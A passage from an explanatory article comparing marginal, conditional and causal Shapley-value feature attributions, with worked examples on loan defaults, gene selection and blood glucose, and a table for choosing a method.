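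The comparison also depends on tuning. Gjølbye and colleagues chose the settings of the tunable methods by comparing explanations with the true shapes on validation images. PatternLocal had several settings to adjust, LIME had one and the plain gradient had none. Someone explaining a real medical model has no such ground truth to tune against. PatternLocal also needs representative training data near each case and images that line up with one another, such as standardised scans rather than holiday photographs.

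### The case for marginal Shapley values

The strongest argument for marginal averaging is that it relies on only one causal fact, that a model's inputs cause its output. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's attribute from the number someone enters into the algorithm. An analyst can change the number without knowing how income, age and debt affect one another in the world.

Conditional values also depend on which unused columns the analyst includes in the explanation. In the correlated-inputs example, explaining the model with $x_1$ alone attributes the full prediction of 1 to $x_1$. Adding the ignored $x_2$ lowers the attribution of $x_1$ to 0.2, though the model hasn't changed. Chen and colleagues saw this in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model of mortality without body mass index, then included the index in the explanation. The index received credit, and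 the importance of the other inputs fell.

They also tested both versions on a model of loan defaults. For each applicant, they set the highest-ranked inputs to their averages one at a time and measured the predicted log odds of default. The predicted risk fell much more when they used the marginal ranking. This illustrates the argument but barely tests it, because in a logistic regression, setting an input to its average changes the log odds by exactly its marginal Shapley value.

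### The case for conditional Shapley values

Supporters of conditional averaging can reply that an explanation shouldn't depend on what a model does with impossible inputs. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, two yes/no inputs are always equal, so the models $f = x_1$ and $g = x_2$ make the same decision about every real case. Marginal values give all the credit to $x_1$ for $f$ and to $x_2$ for $g$, while conditional values divide it equally in both. If $x_1$ were a protected attribute, a lender could replace $f$ with $g$ and obtain a marginal attribution of zero for $x_1$ without changing any decisions.

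Conditional values can also help when the model is only a means of studying the data. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes measured in leukaemia patients. They fitted a lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values. But changing the model can have a similar effect. An elastic net adds a penalty on squared coefficients, which spreads weight over correlated genes.

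Martin and Haufe show that conditional values can mislead even as a description of data. In their example, a patient's blood glucose depends on diabetes and on the carbohydrates in an earlier breakfast:

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + U .$$

$Y$ is 1 for the 15% of patients with diabetes. Carbohydrate intake at breakfast, $C$, has mean 60 and standard deviation 25, and the noise $U$ has standard deviation 10. For a glucose reading of 130, the probability of diabetes is 97% if $C = 30$ but 0.2% if $C = 90$, because a large breakfast explains the high reading without diabetes. Under conditional Shapley values, a large breakfast therefore counts as evidence against diabetes, even though breakfast size and diabetes are independent.

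The alternative, cc-Shapley, observes the input of interest but treats the other inputs as if they had been set by intervention. Breakfast then gets zero, and its help in interpreting the glucose reading is credited to glucose. The method requires a causal graph of the data and two fitted models for every input and every subset of the others. It explains the outcome rather than a particular model, so it would not suit a hospital that wants to know what happens if a nurse records breakfast incorrectly. A classifier that follows the formula would change its answer completely, even though cc-Shapley gives breakfast zero.

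### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Marginal averaging is now a common software default. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP use it unless the user chooses otherwise. Analysts in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) gave the highest clarity rating to a still simpler version, which draws each absent input independently of all the others. That version creates even more unrealistic cases, so its clarity rating is not evidence of accuracy.

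Several papers look for a third option. An early one, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), follows the effects of a change through a causal graph and separates an input's direct effect from its effect through other inputs. *RelShap* (2026) considers inputs calculated from other inputs. If $x_2$ is a function of $x_1$ and the model is linear, respecting that relation moves half of $x_2$'s marginal credit to $x_1$. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) discusses using oblique projections instead of conditional expectations as the value function $v$. In the two examples above, this gives the same answers as the dependent-input decomposition.

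*FADO* (2026) argues that neither marginal nor conditional SHAP values identify how the data arose. The causal justification for marginal values assumes that no input affects another, which is reasonable for numbers entered into a program but not for the personal characteristics those numbers represent. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also says that marginal and conditional values are answers to different questions, and asks authors to state which they computed.

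### Choosing a method for a question

When a model's inputs are correlated, an analyst can learn more from two separate measurements than from one score that compromises between them. For the first, the analyst changes one input while holding the others fixed and reruns the model on many cases. For the second, the analyst reweights the data and records whether the average output changes.

| Changing the input alone | Reweighting by the input | Likely explanation |
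|---|---|---|
| No effect | No effect | The model doesn't use the input, and the input doesn't predict the output |
| No effect | Effect | The model ignores the input but uses something correlated with it |
| Effect | No effect | The input is a suppressor, matters only in combination, or has effects that cancel |
| Effect | Effect | The model uses the input, and correlated inputs may add to the association |

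The gradient measures how much a small sensor error affects the model's output. For a larger change, such as replacing a missing blood test with the average value, rerunning the model with the replacement measures the effect directly. If several inputs change together, marginal Shapley values can divide the effect among them. Reweighting the data is appropriate for a bank that expects older applicants next year, because their incomes and debts will differ too. The dependent-input decomposition suits an analyst who wants effect curves and interactions for cases that occur in practice, without assigning importance to inputs the model doesn't use.

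None of these methods can establish whether losing weight would reduce a patient's risk of diabetes. The answer depends on how weight affects the body, so finding it requires a causal model of the disease as well as an explanation of the classifier.
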